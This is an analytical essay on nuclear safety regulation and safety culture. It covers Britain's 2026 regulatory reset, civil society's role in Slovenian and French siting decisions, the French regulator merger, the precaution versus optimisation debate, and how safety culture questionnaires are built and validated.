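The energy department drew up the principles with the Ministry of Defence, the civil and defence nuclear industries and the regulators. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) likewise lists government, ONR, the Environment Agency and industry representatives.

Neither list includes civil society. The text also limits the word "stakeholder" to regulators and the organisations with legal duties, though it says the guidance is relevant to designers and future operators too. Its call for early engagement with "the right stakeholders" therefore excludes the people who live next to the plant. Civil society groups had answered the taskforce's call for evidence, but that gave them no part in drafting the principles. They might have asked, for example, who decides which risks people accept in daily life.

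#### The Chancellor's letter and the joint reply

The UK government responded to the review in March 2026 and promised to implement the recommendations by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A catalyst for change*. It said it would immediately put one lead regulator in place for nuclear projects, and expected the plan to reduce costs and delays without compromising safety standards.

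The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, also wrote an open letter to regulators and industry leaders, *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry*. She called for a "radical reset at pace" and said she expected everyone's support. If change was too slow, she said, the government would take further steps. She asked leaders to make culture a strategic priority and to report how they were addressing excessive risk aversion, attachment to procedure and reluctance to challenge established practice.

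In July, ONR (2026) published a strategy in which it promised to make proportionate decisions and explain more clearly what counts as acceptable compliance. The same month, it presented its work on culture to a new government oversight panel. ONR said in *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026) that it understood national priorities such as economic growth and energy security, and would keep to its mission of protecting society.

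The joint reply came on 12 November 2026 from a new Nuclear Industry CEO Forum, which ONR leads. ONR called it the first collective response from industry and regulators, in a statement partly reproduced by the campaign site nuclear-news in *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026). The 12 co-signatories include Sellafield, the companies building Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, and defence firms such as BAE Systems Submarines. They warned that without urgent reform Britain risked an energy security gap and rising costs. They also said changes were already under way, including a move from large periodic safety reviews to continuous assurance, and earlier collaboration between operators and regulators.

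#### The case for and against the reset

Defenders see proportionate regulation as compatible with safety, since money and attention spent on a trivial risk are not available for a serious one. Mike Finnerty, ONR's chief nuclear inspector, said that removing unnecessary complexity from safety cases would require "a mindset shift by regulators and industry", as S&P Global reported. The Nuclear Institute, the sector's professional body, also supported the review, and said in *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce report NI reaction* that its members' safety culture and ethics would be key to carrying out the recommendations.

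Others doubt the diagnosis, including Kevin Bampton of the British Occupational Hygiene Society, who says the regulator is harsh because it is short of staff. If he is right, telling inspectors to be less cautious will not give them the time to discuss a fault properly.

The regulator's independence is a more serious concern. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists political pressure and an emphasis on economic goals among the things that can distract a regulator from safety. The Chancellor's letter exposed ONR and the operators to both. ONR now leads a forum of companies whose work it oversees, and an inspector who refuses a request can more easily look like an obstacle to reform. But the forum's announced task is to share case studies and lessons, which is separate from licensing decisions, and the joint principles require regulators to remain independent.

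By November 2026 the parties agreed almost completely in words. Operators and regulators had also begun to agree in interpretation. They had settled some procedures for resolving their differences, but left the central question, how much evidence is enough, to be decided case by case. Their joint reply gives little evidence about agreement in action. The changes it lists are real if the parties describe them accurately, but most save work for both operators and regulators, so neither side had to give anything up.

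A better test would be a decision in which one of the parties has something to lose. ONR might accept a shorter safety case and take the blame if a fault later came to light, or withhold approval from a plant that the government badly wanted. An operator might volunteer an expensive safety measure when its project was already late. The forum plans to share examples of effective culture change, but it will presumably leave out the failures. An outsider would need the full record of contested decisions, including failed challenges, to find out how often the parties keep to their principles under pressure.

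## Case studies and joint workshops: what civil society shares and disputes

Operators, regulators and officials wrote Britain's joint principles without residents or campaigners. To learn what residents and campaigners would have accepted or disputed, researchers have studied places where these groups had a formal role in decisions.

Much of this research treats civil society as a fourth pillar of safety, alongside operators, regulators and technical experts. ECCSSafe, a European research project that reported in 2016, took this view and drew on three cases: the periodic safety reviews of the Fessenheim reactors in eastern France, a waste incinerator at Dorog in Hungary, and the search for a radioactive waste site in Slovenia. The researchers warned that this was a small empirical base. The places were also unusual, because Fessenheim had had a local commission since 1977, the first in France,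 and Slovenia paid for local groups to take part. The cases can therefore show what the public can do where it is organised, but not how common such organisation is.

### Slovenia: a waste site that communities could refuse

Slovenia has one nuclear power station, at Krško, which it owns jointly with Croatia. It needs a permanent repository for its less radioactive waste. In the first search, planners identified five sites using only technical criteria, and residents fiercely opposed all of them. The search collapsed in 1993. It had also received little support from national and local politicians, according to *Identifying remaining socio-technical challenges at the national level* (Kos, Polič and Železnik, 2012).

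The national waste agency, ARAO, restarted its search for a repository site in 1995. This time it combined technical screening with seeking public acceptance at each step, and municipalities could volunteer. ARAO offered them a "local partnership", adapted from a Belgian model and based on a contract between the agency and the municipality. Each partnership informed residents, set up working groups, commissioned independent studies, and discussed the repository's design, its health effects and the compensation. The partnership could only advise, because the local council kept the power to decide, and the municipality could withdraw.

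*Contribution of the local communities to safety and radiation protection* (Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil, 2009) reports that two Slovenian communities withdrew from the site selection process in 2005, two months after joining, and the municipality of Sevnica withdrew in 2006. A Belgian town council vetoed a site the same year. The Slovenian withdrawals left two candidate sites, in Krško and Brežice, about 1.5 kilometres apart and both close to the power station. The European Nuclear Society reports that the Brežice site stalled in 2008, when the government's water department objected that it lay in a flood zone. The government chose the Krško site at the end of 2009. The Slovenia Times' *Work about to start on radwaste repository at Krško* puts the main building contract at €93 million and the planned opening in 2028.

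Local councils therefore helped to decide where the repository would not go, which is more than most public consultations achieve. But the technical corrections came from a government department, which raised the flood risk, and an international peer review, which prompted the agency to study other versions of the design. The case is good evidence that communities can influence siting, but much weaker evidence that they find flaws engineers miss.

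Krško may have accepted the repository without its residents agreeing with the agency about safety. The host area was to receive about €5.2 million a year, half for Krško and half for the municipalities within ten kilometres. Kos and colleagues describe the local communities as torn between opposing the repository and wanting the money. A councillor who voted yes may have thought the site was safe, thought the payment was worth the risk, or reasoned that the waste was already at the power station next door.

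Baudé and Hériard Dubreuil argue for involving communities for a different reason. Over the centuries after a site is chosen, a waste repository stays safe partly because someone keeps watching it and passes on the knowledge of how to do so. A village usually remains after the engineers retire and the companies dissolve. The two argue that a community's ability to keep watch depends on the quality of local debate, local skills, its influence over higher levels of government, how well the site fits the area's own plans, and whether residents could judge for themselves if the facility was justified there. The argument is plausible, but nobody can test it until a repository has been running for several generations.

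The French region of Midi-Pyrénées let outsiders consider whether a waste repository was justified before anyone had proposed a site. A regional observatory of industrial waste brought together elected representatives, campaign groups, companies, officials and experts. They first measured how much waste the region produced, forecast how this would change, and paid outside consultants to study whether a repository was needed. The observatory began work in 1993, and a repository received its operating licence in 1999. Safety engineers usually start comparing options only after someone has decided to build.

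### Nord-Cotentin: what a local commission could find out

France requires a local information commission at every civil nuclear site. Its members include local politicians, environmental associations, trade unionists and scientists. A commission can order its own studies and measurements, and the operator must tell it promptly about any incident.

*The role of the public in the French nuclear sector* (Kerveillant, 2018) draws on three years of fieldwork with the commissions of Nord-Cotentin, in north-west France. Kerveillant sat in on meetings and staff training, read archives and emails, listened to recordings of earlier meetings, visited nuclear sites with members, and interviewed people on all sides. The method is slow and covers only one area, but it can reveal things that people would not put in a questionnaire.

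The commission began in a strong position because the area had an unusual number of scientists, some with national reputations, who taught the other members. Many of these other members had worked at the sites. Over the years, the members learned to work through hundreds of technical reports. After Fukushima, several members travelled to Japan, and they then published a white paper with questions for the operator and the state.

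Commission members had less success with incidents at home. Kerveillant examined three incident reports in depth and found that the operator's account had left out a major fact each time. When the problem was technical and matched the members' skills, the commission and operator investigated it together in detail. When it concerned management or organisation, the operator tended to avoid the question and the inquiry petered out. Davis-Besse and Challenger suggest that outsiders most need to ask about management and organisation, because in both cases engineers knew of a possible problem and managers decided to carry on.

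Nearly everyone involved said they wanted the public to play a larger part. But the safety inspectors Kerveillant interviewed saw little use for the commission as a source of second opinions, except on subjects such as protecting local people and the environment. Several thought the regulator and its technical safety organisation had enough expertise and needed no third expert. Some felt that if a commission made a real contribution to safety, it would mean they had failed at their own job.

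The inspectors had some reason to be sceptical. Commission members often lacked technical training and a method of investigation, and answering a poorly founded question takes time away from inspections. But the objection about time would rule out every backup system. Politicians were also giving the inspectors mixed instructions, asking them to be transparent and to give the commissions more power, but not to go too far with either.

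The independence of the commission's judgement is harder to assess. Former nuclear workers know where to look, but they may also share the operator's assumptions. The industry is the area's main employer, and after 60 years many residents have lost interest in the subject. The county council, which receives money from the nuclear industry, has been responsible for running the commission since 2006.

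Kerveillant concludes that an active and representative commission can improve safety, because it is more likely to notice weak warning signs and makes secrecy harder to maintain. The fieldwork supports these reasons better than it supports the conclusion, since it did not measure safety. IRSN, the technical safety organisation whose staff were among the interviewees, partly funded the research. This does not seem to have softened the findings, which are unflattering to both operators and inspectors.

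Disappointment with public participation in France extends beyond nuclear power. FonCSI's *Citizen participation*, the work of a group that met ten times in 2020 and 2021, reviews the two decades since a chemical explosion in Toulouse. It calls the conclusion reached after a later accident, at the Lubrizol plant, "bitterly disappointing".

### France merges its experts into the regulator

Local commissions with few engineers depend on outside analysis, which in France came mostly from IRSN. Until 2002, IRSN's predecessor belonged to the atomic energy commission, which ran its own nuclear facilities and had a culture of confidentiality. IRSN was independent of the atomic energy commission. It trained local commission members and organised seminars with them, and from March 2016 it published the opinions it wrote for the regulator, except those on defence. Members without technical backgrounds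 could then compare the specialists' advice on their local reactor with the regulator's decision.

A law of 21 May 2024 merged IRSN and the regulator, ASN, into a single authority, ASNR, from 1 January 2025. The government wanted faster decisions because it was planning new reactors. The National Assembly had rejected the merger in 2023, and one of its votes in 2024 went 260 to 259.

Lorino (2024), in *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, gives the fullest critical account of what the public might lose. Previously, expert advice had to pass from one organisation to another in writing, which made it easy to publish. Now ASNR produces both the advice and the decision, and its internal rules have to keep them separate. The law requires ASNR to publish its expert assessments at the same time as the related decisions. Residents who first see an assessment then can use it to criticise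 the decision but not to influence it. ASNR may also withhold an assessment because of the "nature" of the file, a term the law leaves vague. IRSN's unions complained that the office for relations with civil society would move into the communications department, where its work could turn into public relations.

Lorino is less worried about ASNR's present leaders than about what less scrupulous ones could do under the same rules. The corrosion cracks that EDF found in reactor cooling pipes in late 2021 show the kind of pressure such leaders might face. Many reactors were affected, and 16 had to stop. EDF's annual output fell to 279 terawatt-hours, from an average of 380 between 2016 and 2019. Lorino estimates that each day's shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor costs about €1.2 million. Few people in government would have welcomed expert advice to stop more reactors, but such advice is harder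 to ignore once a separate body has published it.

There is also a reasonable case for the merger. The industry minister, Roland Lescure, told parliament that safety sometimes requires a quick decision. A regulator with in-house experts is not unusual either, since the American NRC has them. Lorino accepts that removing administrative delays would be good for safety, but doubts that they take much time compared with tests and data collection, which nobody can safely hurry. The government also reorganised the whole system of oversight without the kind of thorough safety study that operators are expected to do before they reorganise significantly.

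Lorino argues that the old arrangement had proved effective, citing France's 20 years without a serious nuclear incident. This is weak evidence, because serious accidents are so rare that a somewhat worse arrangement would probably have produced the same record. Lorino also advises the French regulator and has published with Kerveillant, so their accounts are not fully independent of each other.

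The merged authority, ASNR, has kept up contact with civil society. In January 2025 it sent its chief inspector to a round table in Luxembourg on transparency and civil society's role in keeping nuclear regulators independent (ASNR, 2025). The European Commission organised the event with campaigners. Joint Project's *Nuclear Topics & Countries* names the network Nuclear Transparency Watch as the co-organiser, while ASNR names Greenpeace. Attending takes an authority little effort, so it would be more informative to count the assessments ASNR withholds and to compare its experts' advice with its decisions in cases where stopping a reactor would be expensive.

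### Who takes part and who pays

Whether outsiders share a principle with the industry depends a good deal on which outsiders the organisers invite. During the Slovenian search, a national stakeholder group met to discuss public participation. Kos and colleagues list 17 members, including four government departments, the power station, its Slovenian owner, the waste agency, the nuclear society, and three municipalities with their partnerships. The members also included an association of ecological movements and a legal centre for campaign groups. None of the local groups that had formed to oppose the repository is on the list.

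Kos and colleagues accuse some of those groups of making questionable claims and manipulating people to win political recognition. That may be fair, but one of the three authors worked for the waste agency, and the groups would probably have given a different account. Kos and colleagues also advise organisers to identify the "key" stakeholders, but admit in a footnote that whoever draws up the list can use it to manipulate the outcome.

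The people who study participation are also a small group. Nadja Železnik wrote the 2012 paper as an employee of the waste agency, and in 2025 she co-wrote a conference poster on civil society's role in European waste research. Moving between the two sides gives someone a rare understanding of both, but it also means that several publications with the same conclusion may rest on the experience of a few people who know each other well.

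Participation needs money, which often comes from the organisation that wants to build the facility. Each Belgian partnership received about €250,000 a year from the national waste agency, plus €150,000 for its project proposal and for studies of the social and economic effects. ARAO paid for the Slovenian partnerships, including their expert studies. Residents could not hire an engineer without such money, but they may hesitate to use it to hire one whom the agency dislikes. The Midi-Pyrénées observatory received less, about €114,000 a year, but from the state, the regional council, the European Commission and two public agencies, so no single funder could close it by withdrawing.

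The reason for involving the public also matters. *Development of local partnership for siting of LILW repository in Slovenia*, a conference paper from ARAO, states that the partnerships were meant "to increase public acceptability" of the repository. An agency with that aim can call the process a success if opposition fades, even if residents have changed nothing about the project. In France, Kerveillant found that inspectors involved the commission mainly to comply with the law and as part of a communications strategy.

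Kos and colleagues recommend that organisers invite the public only if they sincerely intend to consider its proposals, and that they publish each proposal with their response and its effect on the decision. Outsiders can check whether organisers follow the second recommendation. If the record lists a hundred proposals and none changed anything, the participants were probably there to lend legitimacy. The right to withdraw is an even better protection, because a municipality can use it without persuading anyone that its position is correct.

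### Workshops in search of a common denominator

Case studies examine the parties during a dispute, while joint workshops and interviews bring them together in calmer conditions to discuss what they have in common. SITEX-II, the European radioactive waste project that Mraz described, looked for this common ground by interviewing members of campaign groups and technical safety organisations.

Interviews about common ground favour agreement, because people asked what two groups share tend to name broad principles, such as protecting future generations, that almost nobody rejects. Those who agree to an interview also usually believe that talking to the other side is worthwhile. A campaigner who thinks that any discussion of waste disposal helps to keep reactors running has good reason to decline. Such interviews are useful for finding a common vocabulary, but they cannot show how far the two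 groups would agree about a particular repository, let alone what a technical safety organisation would do if its government wanted a quick approval.

EURAD, the European joint research programme on radioactive waste, continued the work on a larger scale. Its UMAN study compared how civil society, technical experts and the organisations that build repositories deal with uncertainty. Responses to uncertainty are a better subject for comparison than general principles, because the groups can agree that something is uncertain and still want to respond differently. For example, a geologist may want to drill another borehole, a waste agency to add a margin to the design, and a residents' group to postpone the decision.

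*Interactions with Civil Society in EURAD* (Dewoghelaere, Geisler-Roblin and colleagues, 2025) first justifies involving civil society by citing the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public the right to obtain environmental information and take part in decisions. If people have a right to a say in what happens near their homes, they have it even if they never find an error in a safety case. The claim that participation makes a facility safer is separate and needs evidence about safety. Supporters often make both claims together, which can give the impression that the legal right is evidence of the safety benefit.

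### Precaution against optimisation

The main disagreement of principle is over what to do when a possible harm is serious but its likelihood is unknown. Supporters of optimisation would weigh the risks of delay against those of the other options, while supporters of the precautionary principle would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

Sweden had to choose between these approaches when its waste company applied to bury spent nuclear fuel in copper canisters, about 500 metres down in granite. Campaign groups argued that the copper might corrode faster than the company expected. On 23 January 2018 the government received two pieces of advice on the application. The nuclear regulator recommended approval, with further checks at each later stage. An environmental court advised against a permit unless the company first produced better evidence on several kinds of corrosion.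 The government approved the repository in January 2022, after the company submitted more evidence.

Slovenia and Croatia also have an interest in the answer, because they based their own plan for deep disposal on the Swedish design, including its copper canisters. As Kos and colleagues describe the plan, fuel from the Krško power station would stay in dry storage until 2068, or until 2088 if the station ran until 2043.

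A simple calculation illustrates the dispute. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the canisters have a flaw that will eventually cause a leak. Another 30 years of corrosion tests would reduce that to 1 in 1,000, because engineers would probably find the flaw and correct it. In the meantime, the fuel stays in a store on the surface, where an accident would do as much harm as the leak. Waiting lowers the repository's risk by 0.9 percentage points, which is 0.03 points per year of waiting, or about 1 in 3,300. Waiting is therefore safer than burying the fuel now only if the yearly chance of an accident at the store is lower than this.

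Someone who favours optimisation would call this the right approach because it counts the danger of delay. Storage needs guards, maintenance and a functioning state for as long as it lasts, and the workers who look after it receive some radiation. A rule based only on whether the repository is proven safe leaves all of this out. Precaution can contradict itself here, since leaving dangerous material on the surface for future governments to look after is also a serious and uncertain harm.

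Someone who favours precaution would answer that the calculation is less informative than it looks. The 1 in 100 is a guess. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, further tests would bring almost no benefit, and if it is 1 in 10, their benefit could far outweigh the risk of storage. Past records are a poor guide to whether a country will still be guarding its fuel properly in 2060. The calculation also gives a leak thousands of years from now the same weight as an accident next year, and discounting future harm would reduce the leak's weight to almost nothing. A mistake in a sealed repository would be much harder to correct than one in a store, which can be inspected and repaired. On this view, it is worth accepting some risk to keep the ability to correct a mistake, especially when nobody can estimate how likely the mistake is.

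Optimisation and precaution are both stronger positions than their opponents tend to allow, and they overlap. A careful optimiser would include the value of waiting for better information, and a careful advocate of precaution would be as suspicious of the store as of the repository. The two sides still disagree about who must produce the evidence and how much is enough, questions the British principles also left open. In Sweden, the regulator was willing to let the company resolve some uncertainties after approval, while the court wanted the answers beforehand.

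Access to cost information also affects which principle outsiders choose. Lorino points out that in France the public can discuss safety, but costs and management have been treated as the operator's own business. Residents who are told that an extra barrier would be "unreasonably expensive" cannot check the claim if they have no way to learn whether that means €1 million or €1 billion. It is then rational for them to insist on precaution, even if they would have accepted the operator's choice after seeing the figures. Part of the apparent conflict of values may therefore come from unequal access to cost information.

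Dividing a project into stages can partly satisfy both sides. A British policy of 2008 let a community that volunteered for a deep repository withdraw at any time until underground construction was about to start. The developer could keep collecting evidence, and the community could wait for the results before accepting the site. But a right to stop loses some of its value as money is spent on the project. A French law of June 2023 allows an operator to start some non-nuclear construction, at its own risk, before it has permission to create the reactor. The government expected this to save one or two years. Lorino welcomes the time saved, provided that the money already spent does not put pressure on the regulator's final decision.

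## Surveys and formal assessments: how safety culture is measured

Studies of local commissions and siting partnerships cover only a few places, and their findings depend heavily on the fieldworkers' judgement. With a questionnaire, researchers can ask thousands of people the same questions and compare the answers numerically. The answers directly measure only safety climate, so the questionnaire's designers have to show that the answers are also evidence of the culture behind it.

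### Building a questionnaire

In 2022 Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, commissioned Alliance Manchester Business School to develop a safety culture questionnaire for the country's nuclear operators. The school also studied ONR's own culture. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues describe in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* how they reviewed earlier models and interviewed ten experts to decide what safety culture consists of. They then interviewed 15 people at eight of the 17 licensed operators, looked through older surveys, and wrote statements for respondents to agree or disagree with on a scale from 1 to 5.

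Next, 14 employees and contractors completed a draft while saying aloud what came to mind. They kept pointing out that their answers depended on which leaders they were thinking of, so the researchers wrote separate statements for senior leaders and line managers. This version had 90 items.

The researchers then used factor analysis, which tests whether the answers group together as the designers expected. If people who say their manager asks for safety ideas also tend to say that the manager takes ideas seriously, the two statements probably measure the same thing. In a first survey of 952 people, some items overlapped with several groups, and the researchers dropped 22. After a second survey of 3,480 people at 15 operators in April 2023, they dropped eight more. The remaining 60 items cover six dimensions: senior leadership, line management, immersion (how valued and engaged people feel),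 accountability, challenge and reporting.

The final version fitted the answers acceptably, although one of the four fit statistics was right at the researchers' limit. They chose the last eight items to delete after seeing the second survey's answers, then measured the fit on those same answers. This tends to make a questionnaire's fit look better than it is, so a third sample would be a stronger test.

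A questionnaire also needs to be reliable, meaning that items on the same subject give consistent results. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, approaches 1 as the answers to those items become more closely correlated. A reliable questionnaire can still measure something other than safety culture.

Siegl and her colleagues wanted to validate the culture scores against safety records, but accidents were too rare and the operators had no common set of records that would allow a fair comparison. They first used employees' ratings of their own organisation's safety performance instead. The culture scores explained 48% of the variation in these ratings, but the same people had supplied both, so anyone who was generally happy at work would probably have given high marks on both.

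A better check came from 67 ONR inspectors, who rated the operators they knew on 11 statements. Operators that the inspectors rated highly also had higher culture scores on all six dimensions. However, some of the statements nearly described safety culture itself, such as whether the operator was open with ONR and whether its decisions put safety first. This is good evidence that inspectors and workers form similar impressions of an operator, but does not show that either impression predicts accidents.

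Challenge had the highest average, at 4.40, and accountability the lowest, at 3.44. Siegl and colleagues conclude that levels of challenge in the industry are very high. But most of the challenge items are about the respondents themselves, for example "If something seems unsafe, I stop and question why", while the accountability items are about the organisation. The difference in scores may arise because people think better of themselves than of their colleagues.

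An earlier study of two British nuclear plants, *An analysis of safety culture attitudes in a highly regulated environment*, also used a 60-item questionnaire. Of the 1,550 employees who received it, 64.7% replied. Their answers also formed six factors, but the list was different and included risk-taking, job satisfaction and complacency. Factor analysis can only group the questions included in a survey. The answers also separated the employees into three groups, which suggested that a single organisation could have two or more safety cultures.

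### From a score to a diagnosis

ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (July 2026) contains the current instructions for using the British inventory. An operator surveys its staff, analyses the results, acts on them and then measures again. The first survey uses all 60 items and takes about 20 minutes, and later surveys can use a version with 30 or 15 items.

ONR suggests investigating any score that is at least one standard deviation below the average for the 15 operators in the second survey. The standard deviation measures how widely the operators' scores vary. For confidence that someone will act on a reported concern, the average is 3.64 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so an operator would investigate a score of 3.32 or less.

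ONR warns against applying these figures to small teams. If one person in a team of ten answers 1 instead of 5, the team's average falls by 0.4, enough to take it from the industry average to below the level for investigation. The benchmark also compares operators only with each other, so if the whole British industry has the same blind spot, no operator will stand out.

Survey scores also don't show the reasons behind them. *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (June 2025), a guide from the regulator ONR for its inspectors, says that a survey alone will usually fall short of the required standard. It favours starting with a survey and then using other methods to find the reasons for the results.

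If a survey finds that maintenance staff have little confidence in the reporting system, assessors could read incident reports and committee minutes to see what happened to earlier concerns. They could also interview staff individually about sensitive cases, hold group discussions to hear where colleagues disagree, and watch a shift handover to see whether anyone mentions a problem. As a rough guide, ONR suggests eight group discussions or 16 individual interviews, and more if the assessors are still learning.

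ONR tells assessors not to rely only on volunteers for interviews, because people who don't come forward often have valuable views. Surveys also miss these people. When an operator invites its whole workforce, ONR regards a completion rate above 30% as adequate. If the 30% who reply give an average score of 4.2, and the other 70% would have given 3.2, the survey overstates the true average of 3.5 by 0.7, however large the workforce is.

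ONR expects a full self-assessment at least every five years, a short survey every year, and an independent assessment at least every ten years. The independent assessors should come from a different culture, so that they do not share the organisation's assumptions.

ONR also wants inspectors to encourage, but not require, operators to use the inventory it commissioned. It has found other surveys in the industry that nobody had tested properly, and a common questionnaire lets operators learn from each other. But if every operator uses the same questionnaire, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. Interviews and observation give some protection, since they can reveal things the questionnaire doesn't cover.

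### Do plants with better scores perform better?

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared survey answers with operating records at nearly every American nuclear site. Morrow and Barnes worked for the regulator, the NRC, and Koves for INPO, the operators' institute, which owned the survey data.

In the summer of 2010 the survey team invited 6,333 randomly chosen staff and long-term contractors to take part. About 48% responded, which gave 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites (97% of all sites). Morrow and colleagues used half of the responses to find how the items grouped and the other half to test that grouping. They cut the items from 110 to 60 and found nine factors: management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility, questioning attitude, communication, personal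 responsibility, the priority of safety, and training quality. The scales were reliable, with alphas between 0.77 and 0.96.

They then correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in the same year and the next. Higher values on these measures mean worse performance, so a negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

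| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | (−0.21) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest a wider weakness | −0.39 | (−0.20) |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28 | (−0.12) |
| Of these, findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Persistent weaknesses that the NRC formally raised | (−0.23) | −0.26 |
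| Level of NRC oversight | (−0.23) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | (−0.22) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | (−0.11) | −0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | (0.01) | (−0.25) |

Of the 22 correlations, 13 are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures overlap, but there is very probably a real association. It is moderate, with paired measures sharing between 7% and 20% of their variation (the square of the correlation).

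Morrow and colleagues also tested all nine factors together, and these explained 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 performance measures. These figures are inflated because there were only 63 sites, so even nine random numbers per site would explain about 15% of the variation by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the figure for unplanned shutdowns from 24% to 12%.

None of this proves that a better culture makes a plant safer, and Morrow and colleagues do not claim that it does. Poor performance could itself lower the survey scores, since several emergency shutdowns in a year would give staff a good reason to rate their plant lower. A competent new management team might also improve both culture and performance. The 2011 results are slightly stronger evidence because the survey came first, but a plant that performed badly in 2010 was probably more likely to do so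 in 2011 anyway. Researchers would need to survey the same plants repeatedly and account for earlier performance to separate these explanations.

The overall score was not significantly linked to workplace accidents, which many studies in other industries use as their main measure of safety. A plant can be good at preventing falls and still manage its reactor badly. Personal responsibility, measured by items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", had the highest average score, 6.54 out of 7, but almost no connection with performance. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people answer more favourably about themselves than about their organisation, which is a reason to doubt the high British score for challenge.

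### One questionnaire in many countries

Different groups can use the same scale differently, which makes their averages hard to compare. European air traffic surveys provide the best evidence on this. *Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) tested a 19-item questionnaire on 5,176 operational staff, such as air traffic controllers, and 1,230 managers in 17 countries. It divided the respondents into eight groups by region and occupation.

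Average scores are comparable only if, in every group, the items group together in the same way, each item is as closely related to the underlying attitude, and people with the same attitude give the same answer. The questionnaire met the first two conditions but clearly failed the third. The main fit statistic fell by 0.152, exceeding the researchers' limit of 0.01. Among managers alone, it fell by only 0.015.

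The same change in safety culture would shift every group's scores by the same amount, but different groups could give the same safety culture different scores. The scores can therefore show change within a group, but not which group has the stronger safety culture. In southern Europe, operational staff gave their managers' commitment to safety an average of 2.50, while managers gave it 4.03. In northern Europe the figures were 4.24 and 4.44. The southern gap is so large that some of it is probably real, but the survey cannot show how much.

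National culture may also affect the scores. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, surveyed 13,616 air traffic employees in 21 countries and found lower scores in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. An organisation's low score may therefore partly reflect the country it operates in.

The same caution applies to moving a questionnaire between industries. Shaw, who managed the British project for ONR, says in *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (2023) that other high-hazard industries could adapt the inventory but would need to test it again. An AI company, for example, would have little use for an item about whether senior leaders regularly perform safety walks.

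### Agreement within groups and between them

An average does not show whether people agree. If ten people all answer 3, the average is 3, and it is also 3 if five answer 1 and five answer 5. Researchers often measure agreement with an index called r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected by chance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If people picked at random from five options, the variance would be 2. If the observed variance is 0.5, the index is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

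Now suppose that equal numbers of operators' staff and residents rate the statement "This plant is safe enough". The staff average 4 and the residents average 2. Each group has a variance of 0.5 and therefore an index of 0.75. The combined mean is 3. Because each group's average is one point from that mean, the combined variance rises by 1 to 1.5, and the index falls to 0.25. Two groups can therefore disagree deeply with each other even when the members of each group strongly agree.

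The combined index can also hide the disagreement if one group is much smaller. With 1,000 staff and 50 residents, the index would be 0.66, which looks like fairly good agreement even though the groups are as far apart as before. Researchers should report each group's results separately.

The index also depends on the chance variance chosen. If politeness kept everyone's answers between 3 and 5, random answers would have a variance of only 0.67, and the index for each group would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. A high index does not prove that a belief is correct, since Japan's regulator and operators might have scored very high before Fukushima on the belief that their plants were safe.

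Morrow and colleagues used related statistics to decide whether they could treat each American site as having its own culture. Judging by their figures, only about 6% of the variation in answers was between sites. The rest was between colleagues at the same site or was noise. With about 46 respondents per site, the site averages were still stable enough to compare, but they are a poor guide to what any one employee thinks.

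### Is the idea too vague to measure?

An early research review for the NRC found that researchers still had to define the essential attributes of safety culture and identify reliable indicators of it. Kirwan, Shorrock and Reader count more than 30 definitions in *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*, but they say that all of them ultimately concern the priority of safety in daily work. They also say that researchers have tested the questions used to measure safety culture.

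The American results partly support this reply, since a meaningless score would not have tracked unplanned shutdowns. But the score might track them without measuring safety culture. Eight of the nine American factors correlated at 0.80 or more with the overall score. Respondents may have been expressing one general opinion of their management, and their answers may contain less detail than the nine labels imply.

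Respondents may also have reasons to lie. Kirwan and colleagues mention an offshore platform that had an accident just after receiving very positive survey scores. The workers knew that honest answers might have cost them the contract. Reader and colleagues kept the countries in their study anonymous partly because public pressure to reach a target could lead organisations to encourage positive answers. Anonymity helps, but it also prevents outsiders from using the results.

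Even honest survey answers can differ from what people do. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* compared hospitals in several countries and found that survey scores sometimes conflicted with observed practices or interviews. Supporters of measurement accept this and use surveys to decide where to look more closely. In the air traffic programme, Kirwan and colleagues followed the questionnaires with workshops for staff and managers. One participating organisation said that its safety reports rose by about 80% between 2006 and 2019 and were much better in quality. That may show greater openness, but the number of reports also depends on the number of incidents, and the evaluation came from people who had worked on the programme.

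Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Dave Lochbaum objected in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that regulators praise safety culture without requiring it, noting that the NRC's 2011 policy statement placed no obligation on plant owners. British law does not mention safety culture, although ONR expects operators to assess it. A regulator could set a minimum score, but this would give every workforce the same reason to lie as the workforce on the offshore platform had. Requiring operators to carry out the assessment and respond to its findings would be safer.

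### What a measure for all three parties would need

None of these questionnaires has been given to operators, regulators and civil society alike, and apparently no other has either. In Britain, operators' staff completed the inventory, while inspectors filled in a different form about the operators. The American survey went only to people who worked at the plants. Regulators are usually not involved in the European air traffic surveys, and Kirwan and colleagues think this may be necessary for staff to answer openly. None of the surveys included residents or passengers.

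A measure for regulators, operators and civil society would first need comparable questions. Residents cannot say whether a line manager checks for safety concerns before work starts, but they can judge a hypothetical case. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about a reactor that may have a cracked cooling pipe, then ask when the reactor should shut down and what evidence would change their minds. They would then have to test whether the groups understood the questions in the same way, as Reader and colleagues did with controllers and managers.

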